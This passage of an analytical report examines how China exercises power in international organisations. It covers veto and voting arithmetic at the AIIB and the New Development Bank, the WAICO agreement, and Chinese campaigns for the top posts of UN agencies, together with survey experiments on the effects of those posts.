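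China has no such power over meetings, because the other members can form a quorum without it. A quorum of governors or directors is a majority of them representing two-thirds of the voting power. To stop a decision, China has to turn up and vote no, or at least withhold its votes, and either way the other members will know who stopped it.

### How secure the veto is

The margin looks thin. China keeps its veto only while its share of the votes is above 25 percent, because at exactly 25 percent the other members would have the three-quarters they need. If China's own votes stayed the same, a 6 percent rise in total votes would cut its share from 26.5 to 25 percent and end the veto.

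But the charter leaves too little room for such a rise without China's consent. The authorised capital is one million shares. If other members bought every share that China doesn't own, share votes and founding votes would total 1,034,200. Basic votes are always 12 percent of all votes, so the overall total would be about 1,175,000, and China's share votes and founding votes alone would make up 25.4 percent of it. Admitting many small states would hardly matter, because the basic votes would still be 12 percent of the total, and China's portion of them was only about 0.2 percent of all votes.

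To end the veto, the governors would have to raise the capital ceiling by about 2 percent and sell all the new shares to others. China can block an increase. If it allowed one, Article 5 would entitle it to a proportional part of the new shares, which it could buy to keep its percentage. China can therefore lose the veto only if it chooses to or stops paying for its shares.

Before European governments joined, Chinese officials had talked of providing up to half of the capital. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2015 that Chinese negotiators had offered to forgo a veto in order to win those governments over. When the founders signed a charter that did contain one, Chinese officials said that it was simply a result of the share formula and that new members would gradually dilute China's votes. The veto does follow partly from the share formula, but the founders also chose the voting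 threshold. The dilution hasn't happened, as membership has roughly doubled while China's share has risen slightly, partly because some founders, such as Brazil, took far fewer shares than the schedule had set aside for them.

China accepted 30 percent of the AIIB's capital rather than half, and fewer votes than its shares alone would have brought. In return, most of the large European economies joined. Lichtenstein notes that a new bank gains credibility with investors by relying on arrangements they already know, and the AIIB soon had a triple-A credit rating, which lets it borrow cheaply. This fits Stone's prediction up to a point. China traded control of everyday decisions for wider participation, but it kept a formal veto over any change to the rules.

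### The American vetoes compared

The United States can similarly veto IMF decisions that require 85 percent of the votes, because it holds 16.5 percent. It would lose this veto if total votes rose by 10 percent while its own stayed fixed, a somewhat wider margin than China has in the AIIB.

The United States also held large founding stakes in development banks. Lichtenstein reports that it had 35 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm in 1947. It began with 42 percent of the capital in the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends in Latin America, and now has 30 percent, almost exactly China's share in the AIIB.

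A country can keep its veto even as its voting share falls, as the United States did at the World Bank. Amendments to the Bank's charter originally required 80 percent of the votes, so the United States needed more than 20 percent to block them. In 1989 the members agreed that the American share would drop below 20 percent, and they raised the threshold to 85 percent. If China ever wanted to let its AIIB share fall, it could ask for the same arrangement and block any capital increase until the other members agreed.

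On this evidence, the AIIB's voting rules favour China about as much as the older banks' rules have favoured the United States, so they do not prove that China was unusually ambitious or restrained.

### The president and the board

The AIIB's charter gives China more power over the choice of president than the World Bank's gives the United States. The World Bank's directors choose its president by a simple majority, and the job has always gone to an American because other governments have accepted the custom. Electing the AIIB's president takes a Super Majority, so China can block any candidate. It can also stop the other members from removing a president. It can't install anyone by itself, since it would need another 48.5 percent of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the governors.

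Both presidents so far have been Chinese former vice-ministers of finance. Jin Liqun led the bank from its opening in January 2016 and served the two five-year terms that the charter allows. Zou Jiayi succeeded him in January 2026. The charter requires only that the president come from a regional member and be chosen through "an open, transparent and merit-based process", so an Indian, an Indonesian or an Australian could hold the job. The two appointments suggest that members may be developing a custom of choosing a Chinese president, similar to the World Bank's custom of choosing an American, but two cases are too few to establish one.

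The president's nationality matters less if the president has little discretion, and the charter sets some limits. The president chairs the Board of Directors but votes only to break a tie, and works under the board's direction. Article 31 says that the president and staff owe their duty "entirely to the Bank", and it obliges members not to try to influence them. But the charter's text can't establish whether staff and members comply. When he resigned in 2023, Bob Pickard, the bank's Canadian communications chief, alleged that they did not, and the bank rejected his account.

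Other provisions give the president considerable discretion. The president appoints and dismisses staff under rules set by the directors, and recommends the vice-presidents. The directors may also delegate project approval, and under a framework that took effect in 2019, the president can approve some of the more routine projects.

The AIIB's directors work part-time and mostly live outside Beijing, whereas World Bank directors work full time and live in Washington. Only a Super Majority of the AIIB's governors could change this, so China could keep the board non-resident even if every other member wanted to move it to Beijing. According to Lichtenstein, the European Investment Bank, which the EU's members own, has had a non-resident board since the 1950s. A non-resident board saves money and keeps directors from interfering in management.

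It also means that most directors know less about what the staff are doing. China is well placed to have the inside knowledge in the AIIB that the United States had in the IMF, because the bank's headquarters are in Beijing and its president has come from the Chinese finance ministry. The charter makes such influence possible, but finding out whether it has affected who gets loans would require examining the lending records.

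### Equal shares in the New Development Bank

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa signed the charter of the New Development Bank in 2014, a year before the AIIB's was signed. They split the initial capital of $50 billion equally, so each began with 20 percent of the votes, even though China's economy was then larger than those of the other four combined.

No founder of the New Development Bank has a veto. The most important decisions need two-thirds of the voting power and the consent of four of the five founders, so the other four can proceed without China. New members have since reduced every founder's share of the votes, though the charter guarantees the five at least 55 percent combined. The presidency rotates among the founders, starting with India and then Brazil, and China hosts the headquarters in Shanghai.

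The two charters were written close together, by the same Chinese government with the same resources, yet China accepted equal shares in the New Development Bank and took a veto in the AIIB. The difference lay in its partners. India and Russia are large states that could have refused to join a bank run by China, and India pressed hard for equal shares. Most AIIB founders were much smaller, and many wanted the money. Stone's theory implies that a leading state has less freedom where several members are strong, and the New Development Bank fits that. The case shows that China will accept equality when it can't otherwise reach an agreement with other large states, but not that China prefers it.

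### The WAICO agreement, article by article

WAICO differs in that it has no capital to lend and gives each member one vote. According to Caixin Global (2026), it operates outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement in detail and describes the organisation as a project "devised and so far executed by one state". The agreement's main provisions are as follows.

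| Article | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Purposes and functions | Wider access to AI, cooperation, and shared work on risks; civilian uses only |
| 5 | Organs | A Council and a Secretariat |
| 6 | Council | Makes the decisions; elects its chair at a yearly plenary, with regard to geographical balance |
| 7 | Voting | Quorum of two-thirds of members; consensus, or failing that two-thirds of members present and voting |
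| 9 | Money | Members' dues, outside contributions, and revenue from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to every state; the Council approves applications |
| 15 | Entry into force | After three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | At least one year's written notice |

The functions Magliveras lists from Article 3 are mostly practical, such as matching members that need AI services with members that can supply them, training people, and encouraging open-source software. A more political function is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This leaves each government free to say no, and nothing in his account of the agreement gives the Council power to legislate for members. Magliveras nonetheless imagines WAICO producing binding rules that could then shape discussions at the UN.

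The voting rule matters most for judging China's formal power. Members first seek consensus, and at that stage any member, including China, can hold up a decision. If they can't agree after exhausting "every effort", they vote, and China has one vote like every other member and no veto. Much may depend on who decides that every effort has been exhausted. That would normally be the chair, but the agreement does not define the chair's powers.

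With the 29 original signatories as members, as few as 14 could carry a decision. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is one too few. The table gives the thresholds for three sizes of membership if nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum | Votes needed if all attend |
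|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

If all 38 members attended, China would need 12 allies to block a decision by voting against it. It would need the same number to block one by staying away, because the remaining 25 members would fall short of a quorum.

Magliveras also worries about WAICO's early period, because the organisation comes into existence with only three ratifications. He calculates that with three members, a single vote in favour could settle a matter. This is again a miscount. The quorum would be two, and two-thirds of two is 1.3, so both members would have to vote in favour. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, since "present and voting" normally leaves out abstentions.

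His underlying concern is still sound. Three states could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues before most signatories had joined, and latecomers would need a two-thirds majority to change them. The AIIB's charter set a higher bar, requiring ratification by at least ten states that together held half the allotted capital. WAICO's low bar was presumably chosen because it gets the organisation working sooner, but it also favours the governments that ratify first.

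China was the first country to ratify the agreement creating WAICO, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the text of the decision that Xinhua released. At that point, WAICO needed two more ratifications to come into being.

Signatures have been easier to get. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) counts 29 countries at the ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July. By 9 November, the ministry's spokesman was referring to 38 founding members, the business news outlet Yicai reported.

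SESEC, a European standards liaison project in China, lists the first 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any member of the G-7. SESEC notes that most of them have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will end up adopting standards led by China.

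China therefore outweighs the other members of WAICO in AI far more than it outweighs those of the AIIB, yet it has much less formal power in WAICO. Stone would expect this pattern, but other factors could also explain it. Organisations that lend no money usually give each state one vote, and it would have been hard to persuade developing countries to accept weighted voting after years of Chinese speeches about the equality of states. WAICO also has little yet that China would need a veto to protect.

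Money is the more likely source of influence. The Council will set dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union (the UN agency for mail), which has ten classes of payer and a special class for the least developed countries. Article 9 also allows contributions from governments, companies, individuals and other organisations, if the Council approves them and they do not distort WAICO's purposes. The AIIB's charter has a very similar safeguard for outside money. Neither safeguard stops a donor from funding only the permitted activities it prefers. Because so many of its members are poor, WAICO may well depend on Chinese money for anything ambitious.

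### Hosting the secretariat

All three organisations have their headquarters in China, the AIIB in Beijing and the other two in Shanghai. China's hold on the AIIB's headquarters is as secure as its veto there, because Article 32 of the charter names Beijing and amending the charter requires a Super Majority.

Hosting an organisation gives a government ordinary advantages. Its officials can meet the staff at short notice, and its citizens can take junior jobs without moving abroad, from which some are later promoted. The government issues the visas and often supplies the building and the first employees. Early staff have more influence than their rank suggests because a new organisation has few established practices and they write the first drafts of its documents.

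The International Mangrove Center, a small intergovernmental organisation in Shenzhen that works to protect coastal forests, shows how this happens. Its council first met in July 2026 and had to adopt rules of procedure. An interim secretariat had written all 52 articles. According to the centre's paper for that meeting, seven countries sent in 25 comments on matters such as the quorum, the right to representation and the duties of a host country. The secretariat added most of them to the text. It rejected requests to make French and Spanish working languages, saying the budget would not cover them, and left the duties of host countries for a later document that it would draft itself.

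Secretariats everywhere do the same, the reasons given were plausible, and the council could have rejected the draft. But seven countries commented, and the secretariat decided how to handle each comment before the council met. WAICO will also need rules of procedure, which will have to set out the chair's powers and perhaps define when consensus has failed. Whoever drafts those rules in Shanghai will have more influence over how the Council works than China's single vote suggests.

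China has also sought to host the secretariat of a treaty that it didn't lead. The high seas treaty, which allows governments to create protected areas in waters beyond any country's control, entered into force in January 2026. That month China offered the port city of Xiamen as the seat, in competition with Valparaíso in Chile and Brussels in Belgium. Under the treaty, the parties choose the seat at their first conference, so China can't write the location into a founding charter and has to win other governments' support.

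## China's campaigns for top posts in UN agencies

China can't write its advantages into the founding charter of an existing UN agency, so to get a Chinese national into the top post it has to nominate someone and win over other governments. These campaigns show how hard China works to put its own people in such jobs, which bears on Stone's prediction that influence runs through officials with discretion. The evidence is observational, though, and China is presumably more likely to enter races it expects to win.

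### How an agency chooses its head

Most specialized agencies elect their heads by secret ballot, with one vote per participating state. Every member votes at the FAO and the ITU. At the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries industrialize, a board of 53 states picks the winner and the full membership confirms the choice. A Council of 36 states chooses the secretary-general of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). By custom, an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the IMF, so in practice China can compete for 13 of the 15 posts.

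Regional bargaining usually reduces the number of candidates before a vote. UN members belong to five regional groups, which often try to agree on one candidate, and many governments expect a post to rotate among regions. The FAO has had no European head since 1975, and its four heads since then came from Lebanon, Senegal, Brazil and China (FAO, 2023).

Experience helps a candidate, and three of the five Chinese nationals who have won these posts already held senior jobs in the agency they went on to lead. Governments also trade support across elections. One country may back another's candidate at the FAO in return for a vote when it seeks a council seat. States fill many UN seats every year, so a government with embassies almost everywhere can offer many such trades.

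Aid, debt relief and investment are the most controversial tools. Votes are hard to buy in a secret ballot, since a government can accept the favour and then vote as it likes. But a rival candidate's withdrawal is public, so paying for one is safer than paying for a vote.

### Wins and defeats since 2006

The table covers China's best-known bids.

| Year | Post | China's candidate | Who decided | Result |
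|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Head of WHO | Margaret Chan | 34-member board, then all members | Won |
| 2013 | Head of UNIDO | Li Yong | 53-member board, then all members | Won |
| 2014 | Head of the ITU | Zhao Houlin | All members | Won unopposed |
| 2015 | Secretary-general of ICAO | Liu Fang | 36-member Council | Won |
| 2017 | Head of UNESCO | Tang Qian | 58-member board, then all members | Lost |
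| 2019 | Head of the FAO | Qu Dongyu | All members | Won, 108 of 191 votes |
| 2019 | Head of the UN drugs office | Andy Tsang | UN Secretary-General | Lost |
| 2020 | Head of the intellectual property agency | Wang Binying | 83-member committee, then all members | Lost, 28 votes to 55 |

Chan came from Hong Kong, where she had run the health department. Li, a vice-minister of finance, beat five rivals for his post. He was the first mainlander to head a UN agency, according to Zuo in *Vice-finance minister Li Yong becomes first mainland Chinese to head a UN*.

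China won all four of these races before 2017 and one of the four since. Other governments, above all the United States, paid much more attention to the later races. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, and it leaves out bids that China considered and dropped after counting likely votes, so China's real success rate is probably lower than five in eight.

### The FAO election of 2019

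The aid-industry news site Devex reported that five candidates entered the race to lead the FAO. China's candidate, Qu Dongyu, was its vice-minister of agriculture and held a doctorate from Wageningen, a Dutch university known for farm science. The others came from France, Georgia, India and Cameroon.

American officials set out early to stop Qu. *Outfoxed and Outgunned* (Lynch and Gramer, 2019) describes a mid-January meeting at which Kevin Moley, the State Department official in charge of relations with international organisations, told visiting American diplomats to do everything they could to thwart Beijing's ambitions.

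The same month, China forgave Cameroon about $78 million of debt. The news came after Yang Jiechi, an envoy of Xi Jinping, met Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, in Yaoundé (Africanews, 2019). In March Cameroon's candidate, Médi Moungui, withdrew. *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (Lam and Fung, 2020) presents the two events together as an example of China turning its wealth into influence. Beijing's reticence added to the suspicion. According to CNN (2019), China explained the deal publicly only after a Chinese news report had greatly overstated the write-off, at $5.2 billion.

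A fairly convincing alternative explanation is that the debt relief was routine. China's foreign ministry told CNN that China was waiving interest-free loans that Cameroon had not repaid by the end of 2018. Xi had offered the same terms to poor and indebted African countries at a summit in Beijing in September 2018. China had also cancelled Cameroonian debt before. AidData's *Chinese Government cancels $34 million of the Government of Cameroon's outstanding obligations* records a cancellation of about $34 million in 2001. AidData also records a later agreement, made when China was writing off old interest-free loans across Africa, that cancelled about $32 million of debts dating from 2005 or earlier. The 2019 waiver was only about 1.4 percent of Cameroon's external debt, which Africanews puts at $5.7 billion.

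So China would probably have forgiven Cameroon's debt even if Cameroon had not had a candidate in the race. Yang could still have used the visit to ask Biya for a favour in return, but the waiver is weak evidence that he did.

India's candidate left the race to lead the FAO on 13 June, ten days before the vote, after months of campaigning, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why. *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns* (Chadwick, 2019) quotes an FAO source who thought the decision had come from India's prime minister and not from the campaign.

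Chadwick also obtained an unofficial paper that the United States sent to FAO members shortly before the vote. In it, the United States wrote, "Our primary objective is to beat the Chinese candidate," and urged members to support whichever of the French and Georgian candidates had the better chance in a given round. It accused Chinese heads of other organisations of a bias towards Beijing's foreign policy, mentioned "instances of pressure" in the campaign, and reminded delegates that the ballot was secret.

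Lam and Fung report a claim by US officials that China had threatened to cut off key exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay if they did not support Qu's bid to lead the FAO. The South China Morning Post's *World poised for secret ballot that could pick China to lead FAO* cites insiders who said China had used its financial power to win African support. Diplomats cited by The Diplomat (2022) said China also pressed developing countries for evidence of their votes, which a vote buyer would need in a secret ballot. These accounts are hard to check because they come mostly from China's opponents or from unnamed sources.

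Qu won in the first round on 23 June with 108 of the 191 votes. Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle of France, whom the European Union supported, got 71, and Davit Kirvalidze of Georgia, the American favourite, got 12.

The split between Europe and the United States was not enough by itself to lose them the election, because their candidates' combined 83 votes fell short of the 96 needed for a majority. At least 13 of Qu's supporters would have had to vote differently to force a second round. If Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Cameroon all voted for him, he would still have had 104 votes without them. Pressure could have decided the election only if it worked on many more governments than those named in the public allegations.

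Qu also had an advantage that did not come from Chinese pressure. After India and Cameroon left the race, he was the only candidate from outside Europe and its neighbourhood, and the FAO had chosen heads from developing countries for over forty years. Issues in Science and Technology notes that China lobbied with particular success among countries that had received its investment and support. Those countries are largely the ones that would have preferred a candidate from the developing world anyway, and because the ballot was secret, no voting data can separate the two motives. If any Chinese action was decisive, it was more likely getting rivals to withdraw than buying votes.

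France and the EU also campaigned hard. Chadwick's source at the FAO said that they had sent a large group of staff to Rome to lobby for Geslain-Lanéelle, and that the French and the Chinese each suspected the outgoing head of favouring the other.

### Defeat at the intellectual property agency

In March 2020, China lost the election to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs the international filing systems for patents and trademarks. Its candidate, Wang Binying, had worked at WIPO since 1992 and had been a deputy director-general since 2009. She lost to Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's intellectual property office, by 55 votes to 28. *China and the UN System* (Godement, 2020) calls it a crushing defeat that few had expected to be so clear.

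Wang was at least as well qualified as Qu had been, and China was no poorer than it had been eight months earlier, but the opposition had changed. The State Department had created a special envoy post to counter Chinese influence in the UN, and China's opponents now had one strong candidate instead of two. Tang was Asian and came from a small state, so governments could vote against China without backing a Western candidate. The agency's focus on intellectual property also hurt China. Although China had filed almost half of the world's patent applications in 2018, American and European officials had long accused it of failing to protect other people's inventions.

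The two races differed in too many ways to tell which difference lost China the votes. But the WIPO result counts against the idea that Chinese money reliably wins these elections, since Lam and Fung cite reports that China was offering investment and jobs for votes there too.

China also failed in 2019 to win the top post at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which the Secretary-General fills by appointment rather than election. António Guterres chose Ghada Waly of Egypt over China's candidate, Andy Tsang, a former chief of the Hong Kong police. This outcome runs against Stone's theory, which suggests that a powerful state does better when it has to persuade one official in private than when it has to win a secret ballot. But there were mass protests against the Hong Kong police that year, and almost any Secretary-General would have found Tsang's appointment difficult to defend.

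### What an unopposed re-election is worth

Iraq and Tajikistan nominated rivals to Qu when he sought a second term in 2023. The FAO's record shows that Iraq withdrew its candidate on 6 March, a week after nominations closed, and Tajikistan withdrew its own on 3 April. Qu then won 168 of 182 votes, although Western governments had criticised him widely, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese head of UN’s Food and Agriculture Organisation re-elected*.

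Qu's vote probably rose from 108 to 168 because he had no rival in 2023, not because China won over 60 governments. In November 2026 Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States, also unopposed, won a second term as head of the ITU with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. That is 95 percent, against Qu's 92. The same conference was divided enough to need a third round for the post of her deputy, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026). Incumbents without rivals get nearly everyone's vote, whatever members think of the country that nominated them. It matters more that no rival stayed in the 2023 race, and the FAO's record gives no reasons for the withdrawals.

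### From four agencies to one

Most accounts date China's peak to 2019, when Qu's victory meant that Chinese nationals led four of the 15 agencies. If Chan is counted, they had led four at once before.

| Period | Agencies with a Chinese head | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 – June 2013 | WHO | 1 |
| July 2013 – December 2014 | WHO, UNIDO | 2 |
| January – July 2015 | WHO, UNIDO, ITU | 3 |
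| August 2015 – June 2017 | WHO, UNIDO, ITU, ICAO | 4 |
| July 2017 – July 2019 | UNIDO, ITU, ICAO | 3 |
| August 2019 – July 2021 | UNIDO, ITU, ICAO, FAO | 4 |
| August – November 2021 | UNIDO, ITU, FAO | 3 |
| December 2021 – December 2022 | ITU, FAO | 2 |
| Since January 2023 | FAO | 1 |

The number of Chinese agency heads fell after 2021 as Liu, Li and Zhao each left after two terms and people from other countries succeeded them. No Chinese head lost a re-election, so the drop is weaker evidence of a collapse in influence than it appears. In 2026, China had no candidate against Bogdan-Martin at the ITU, which Zhao had led until the end of 2022.

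China did win lesser seats at the ITU that month. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that members re-elected China to the 48-state Council, where it has sat since 1972. They also re-elected Cheng Jianjun, a Chinese expert, to a second term on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the rules on radio frequencies and helps settle disputes about interference. Cheng is due to chair the board in 2027.

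Godement points out that in early 2020, when China had four posts, no other country had more than one. By January 2026 China was behind several of its competitors, according to *国連の15の専門機関トップ* (2026), the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of the 15 agencies and their heads. Nationals of EU countries led three agencies (the IMF, UNIDO and the International Fund for Agricultural Development), Americans led the World Bank and the ITU, and Japanese nationals led ICAO and the postal union. The other eight heads, including Qu, came from eight different countries. Britain, France and Russia had no posts.

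These totals depend on who counts as an agency's head. ICAO has both a council president and a secretary-general. Japan's list counts the president, who is Japanese, whereas the usual figure of four agencies for China counts the secretary-general, who was Chinese. By Japan's method, China led three agencies at its 2020 peak. Japan and China each led one in January 2026 if the secretary-general counts as ICAO's head.

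### Why a count of posts doesn't measure control

The number of posts a country wins is a reasonable measure of its effort, because winning one takes diplomatic favours and often money. It also measures access, because an agency head usually controls many appointments and sees drafts before member states do, and governments can reach a compatriot by phone.

Holding the top post does not by itself give a country control of an agency. Member states still approve the budget and the programme, and the head needs money from donors who may not like the country that nominated them. According to The Diplomat, about three-quarters of the FAO's funding comes from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Counting the agencies a country leads also makes little sense, because they differ greatly in importance and a count gives UNIDO the same weight as the WHO.

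The number of agencies led by Chinese nationals also does not show whether those leaders cause the agencies to favor China. If China runs candidates in agencies where it already has many supporters, those agencies might favor it whoever leads them. To test whether the leader makes a difference, researchers would need to compare what an agency does before, during and after a Chinese national's term.

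### Deputies, staff and junior posts

Deputies attract less attention than heads and often stay longer. Godement counted seven Chinese deputy directors-general in 2020, a record for any country. *People’s Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026), a more recent survey by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists Chinese nationals as of April 2026 as deputy heads of UNIDO and WIPO, as an assistant director-general of the International Labour Organization, and in the second-highest post at the UN Development Programme (UNDP). It lists none in the top leadership of WHO, UNESCO, the postal union, the World Food Programme or UNICEF. The commission advises the US Congress and is generally suspicious of Beijing, but its memo consists mostly of names and careers.

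Several of these people came straight from Chinese ministries. Others have spent their careers in the UN, including Wang, who stayed on as a deputy at WIPO after her defeat, and Xu Haoliang of UNDP, who joined the UN system in 1994 and was UNDP's acting head for more than five months in 2025. It would be a mistake to treat both groups as equally close to Beijing, regardless of what the party expects of them.

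Zou Ciyong's career shows how China can keep access to a UN agency after the agency's Chinese head leaves. Zou moved from China's finance ministry to UNIDO in 2013, the year Li, from the same ministry, became its director general. Zou became deputy to the director general in June 2022, six months after a German had replaced Li.

Chinese diplomats have also led the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs since 2007. The Secretary-General appoints the department's head, and the post seems to go to China by custom. Other large powers have similar arrangements. For decades, Americans led UNICEF and French nationals led UN peacekeeping.

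Lower down, China has fewer people than the UN's own formula would give it. The UN Secretariat has a target range for each country's share of several thousand professional posts. Dues make up 55 percent of the formula, population 5 percent, and membership, which is the same for every state, the remaining 40 percent. China pays about 20 percent of the dues and has about 17 percent of the world's people, so the middle of its range is

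0.55 × 20 + 0.05 × 17 + 40/193 ≈ 12 percent.

The range runs 15 percent either side of the midpoint, or roughly 10 to 14 percent of the posts. In 2000, when China paid about 1 percent of the dues, the same formula gave a midpoint of under 2 percent. The target has risen more than sixfold in 25 years, while staff hired under the old targets may stay until they retire. China has been below its range in recent years, as have the United States and Japan. Beijing can fairly say that it has too few staff, even while others complain that Chinese nationals hold too many of the top posts.

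One remedy is to pay for junior staff. Under the UN's Junior Professional Officer programme, a government covers the cost of a young professional, usually one of its own citizens, for two or three years and hopes that the UN will then keep them. European countries and Japan have done this for decades, and China began more recently. Xu held a junior post of this type in Kazakhstan in the 1990s. A Chinese national, Lu Haitian, now heads the office that manages the programme for the Secretariat. The office also manages the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, which China set up in 2016. Lam and Fung noted in 2020 that China was the fund's only contributor and that Chinese officials held four of the five seats on its steering committee. Combining staff posts and earmarked money in one office probably gives China more day-to-day access than another deputy director-general would.

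### The next FAO race

Qu can't run again when his term ends at the end of July 2027, because the FAO limits its heads to two consecutive terms. Governments have until the end of 2026 to nominate candidates, according to eFeedLink (2026), and members will vote by secret ballot in the summer of 2027.

EU farm ministers agreed unanimously in February 2026 to look for a single European candidate, according to RTÉ's *No EU candidate yet agreed to run as UN food agency chief*. But three were still competing in late September, according to The Irish Times' *Not in Europe’s interest ‘to have multiple candidates in UN election’* (2026): Phil Hogan of Ireland, Luis Planas of Spain and Maurizio Martina of Italy, who is already one of Qu's deputies. Unless a Chinese candidate wins this race or an earlier one at another agency, no UN agency will have a Chinese head in August 2027, for the first time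 in more than twenty years.

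## What holding a UN post changes: statistical and experimental tests

Researchers have studied what a top post brings the home government by comparing agencies before and after a national of a given country took over, and by asking randomly assigned groups of people to react to heads of different nationalities. A Chinese head seems to improve China's image among some sceptics but damage the agency's. Having a national in charge probably also gets a country more of its people on the agency's staff. Nobody has yet found that the head's nationality affects which countries get an agency's projects.

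### Projects for China's friends

In *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) tested whether UN agencies favour China's friends when a Chinese national runs them. They collected records of 12,481 country-projects, such as training programmes and workshops, from 11 agencies between 1988 and 2022. They counted four of these agencies as having had a Chinese head: the FAO, the ITU, ICAO and UNIDO.

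The study identified China's friends by their votes in the UN General Assembly, using three cutoffs (the closest 10 percent, 25 percent and 50 percent of countries). It then tested whether those countries got more projects while a Chinese national was in office, or from that point onwards. It ran the same tests for countries close to the United States, which a partisan Chinese head might want to punish.

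Neither group's projects changed detectably under any of the three definitions. The result held when Arias and Hulvey used shares of projects instead of counts, and when they defined friends by economic ties, such as a trade agreement with China or senior officials' attendance at a Belt and Road summit. Agency heads from other countries made no detectable difference either. Perhaps no agency head can steer projects much, or perhaps the measure is too coarse to detect their influence.

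Arias and Hulvey's test could probably have missed a fairly large shift in the number of projects. They plot their estimates on an axis that runs from 40 fewer projects a year to 60 more, but the database averages only about 32 projects per agency per year. The four Chinese heads served about 26 years between them within the period, and two were still in office for all or nearly all of 2022, so there is hardly any evidence on what happens after a Chinese head leaves. Counting projects also gives a short workshop the same weight as a programme lasting several years.

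The null result is still evidence against the claim that Chinese heads routinely run agencies to benefit countries friendly to Beijing. It is weaker evidence against Stone's theory, which predicts few overrides in ordinary business such as technical assistance.

### Whether staff try to please a Chinese director

Staff who want promotion might guess what their director would like and do it without being told. This idea comes from research on American influence in the World Bank. Arias and Hulvey tested it on 200 people who had worked for international organisations, recruited through LinkedIn advertisements.

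The researchers told each participant that the agency's head was Chinese, American or Swiss, with Switzerland as the neutral baseline. Participants then chose between pairs of invented projects that varied at random in region, topic, official priority, the recipient country's political freedom and partner (the World Bank, the AIIB or none). This let the researchers estimate how much each feature raised a project's chance of being chosen. Staff who wanted to please a Chinese director should have picked more projects in Asia, in less free countries and with the AIIB.

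In Arias and Hulvey's experiment, having a Chinese or American director did not change which projects participants chose. Arias and Hulvey also varied whether the agency was cooperating with the AIIB or the World Bank, to hint at the director's agenda, and the choices were nearly identical. Whether a project was labelled high-priority mattered by far the most.

This is decent evidence that a director's nationality alone doesn't sway experienced staff. But respondents' careers didn't depend on their answers, and people who volunteer for a survey about their profession may want to look impartial. A partnership with the AIIB is a much weaker signal than a director asking for something in person. If the director decides which projects are labelled high-priority, staff who follow the label are still indirectly following the director's wishes.

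The standing of these two null results is a little uncertain because the project data and the staff experiment come from the January 2024 draft of Arias and Hulvey's article. The article was published in 2025 in a special issue of *The Review of International Organizations*. *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2025), the introduction to that issue, describes only the article's surveys of the French and Brazilian public.

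### What the French and Brazilian public thought

For the public surveys, Arias and Hulvey chose France, where people are wary of China, and Brazil, where they are friendlier. French respondents rated the threat from China at 3.25 on average on a five-point scale, and Brazilians rated it at 2.22. The surveys covered 537 people in France and 533 in Brazil. Each person read a short article about the election of a new UN head, who was Swiss, Chinese or American. The table gives the draft's figures for the changes relative to a Swiss head, in percentage points.

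| Outcome | France | Brazil | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in China, with a Chinese head | about +6 | no significant change | not given |
| UN's legitimacy, with a Chinese head | about −10 | −7 | −9 |
| UN's legitimacy, with an American head | not given | no significant change | about −5 |

A Chinese head also made French respondents about six points more likely to see room for cooperation with China, and more open to Chinese aid, infrastructure and business deals. It did not affect their interest in diplomacy with Beijing. Brazilian opinion of China mostly moved in the same direction, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. The exception was support for China over the United States as the world's most powerful country in ten years, which rose by seven points. An American head had no detectable effect on the image of the United States.

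Arias and Hulvey attribute the difference between the two countries to a ceiling effect, meaning that Brazilians already liked China too much for their opinion to rise further. That can't be the whole explanation, because a threat score of 2.22 on a scale that starts at 1 could still have fallen by more than a point. Chance may account for some of the difference. Only about 180 people in each country read each version of the article, so a six-point change is close to the smallest the survey could detect.

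The draft includes an inference that the effect on China's reputation would be positive for most audiences abroad. The claim in the published article seems narrower. In Dellmuth and Tallberg's summary, Chinese leadership makes China look more responsible to people in France but not in Brazil.

The gain may also be fragile. *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism* (Han, Han and Zhang, 2025) reports a US survey experiment on a related question. Americans who read only about China's contributions to international organisations saw China as less threatening, but those who were also reminded of its authoritarian government did not. News coverage of a Chinese agency head often includes that reminder.

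### The cost to the organisation

The UN lost more legitimacy than China gained in reputation, and the loss appeared in both countries. Arias and Hulvey measured legitimacy with an index of questions about respondents' views of the UN. The article described no misconduct by the new head, so the head's nationality was enough to lower the score.

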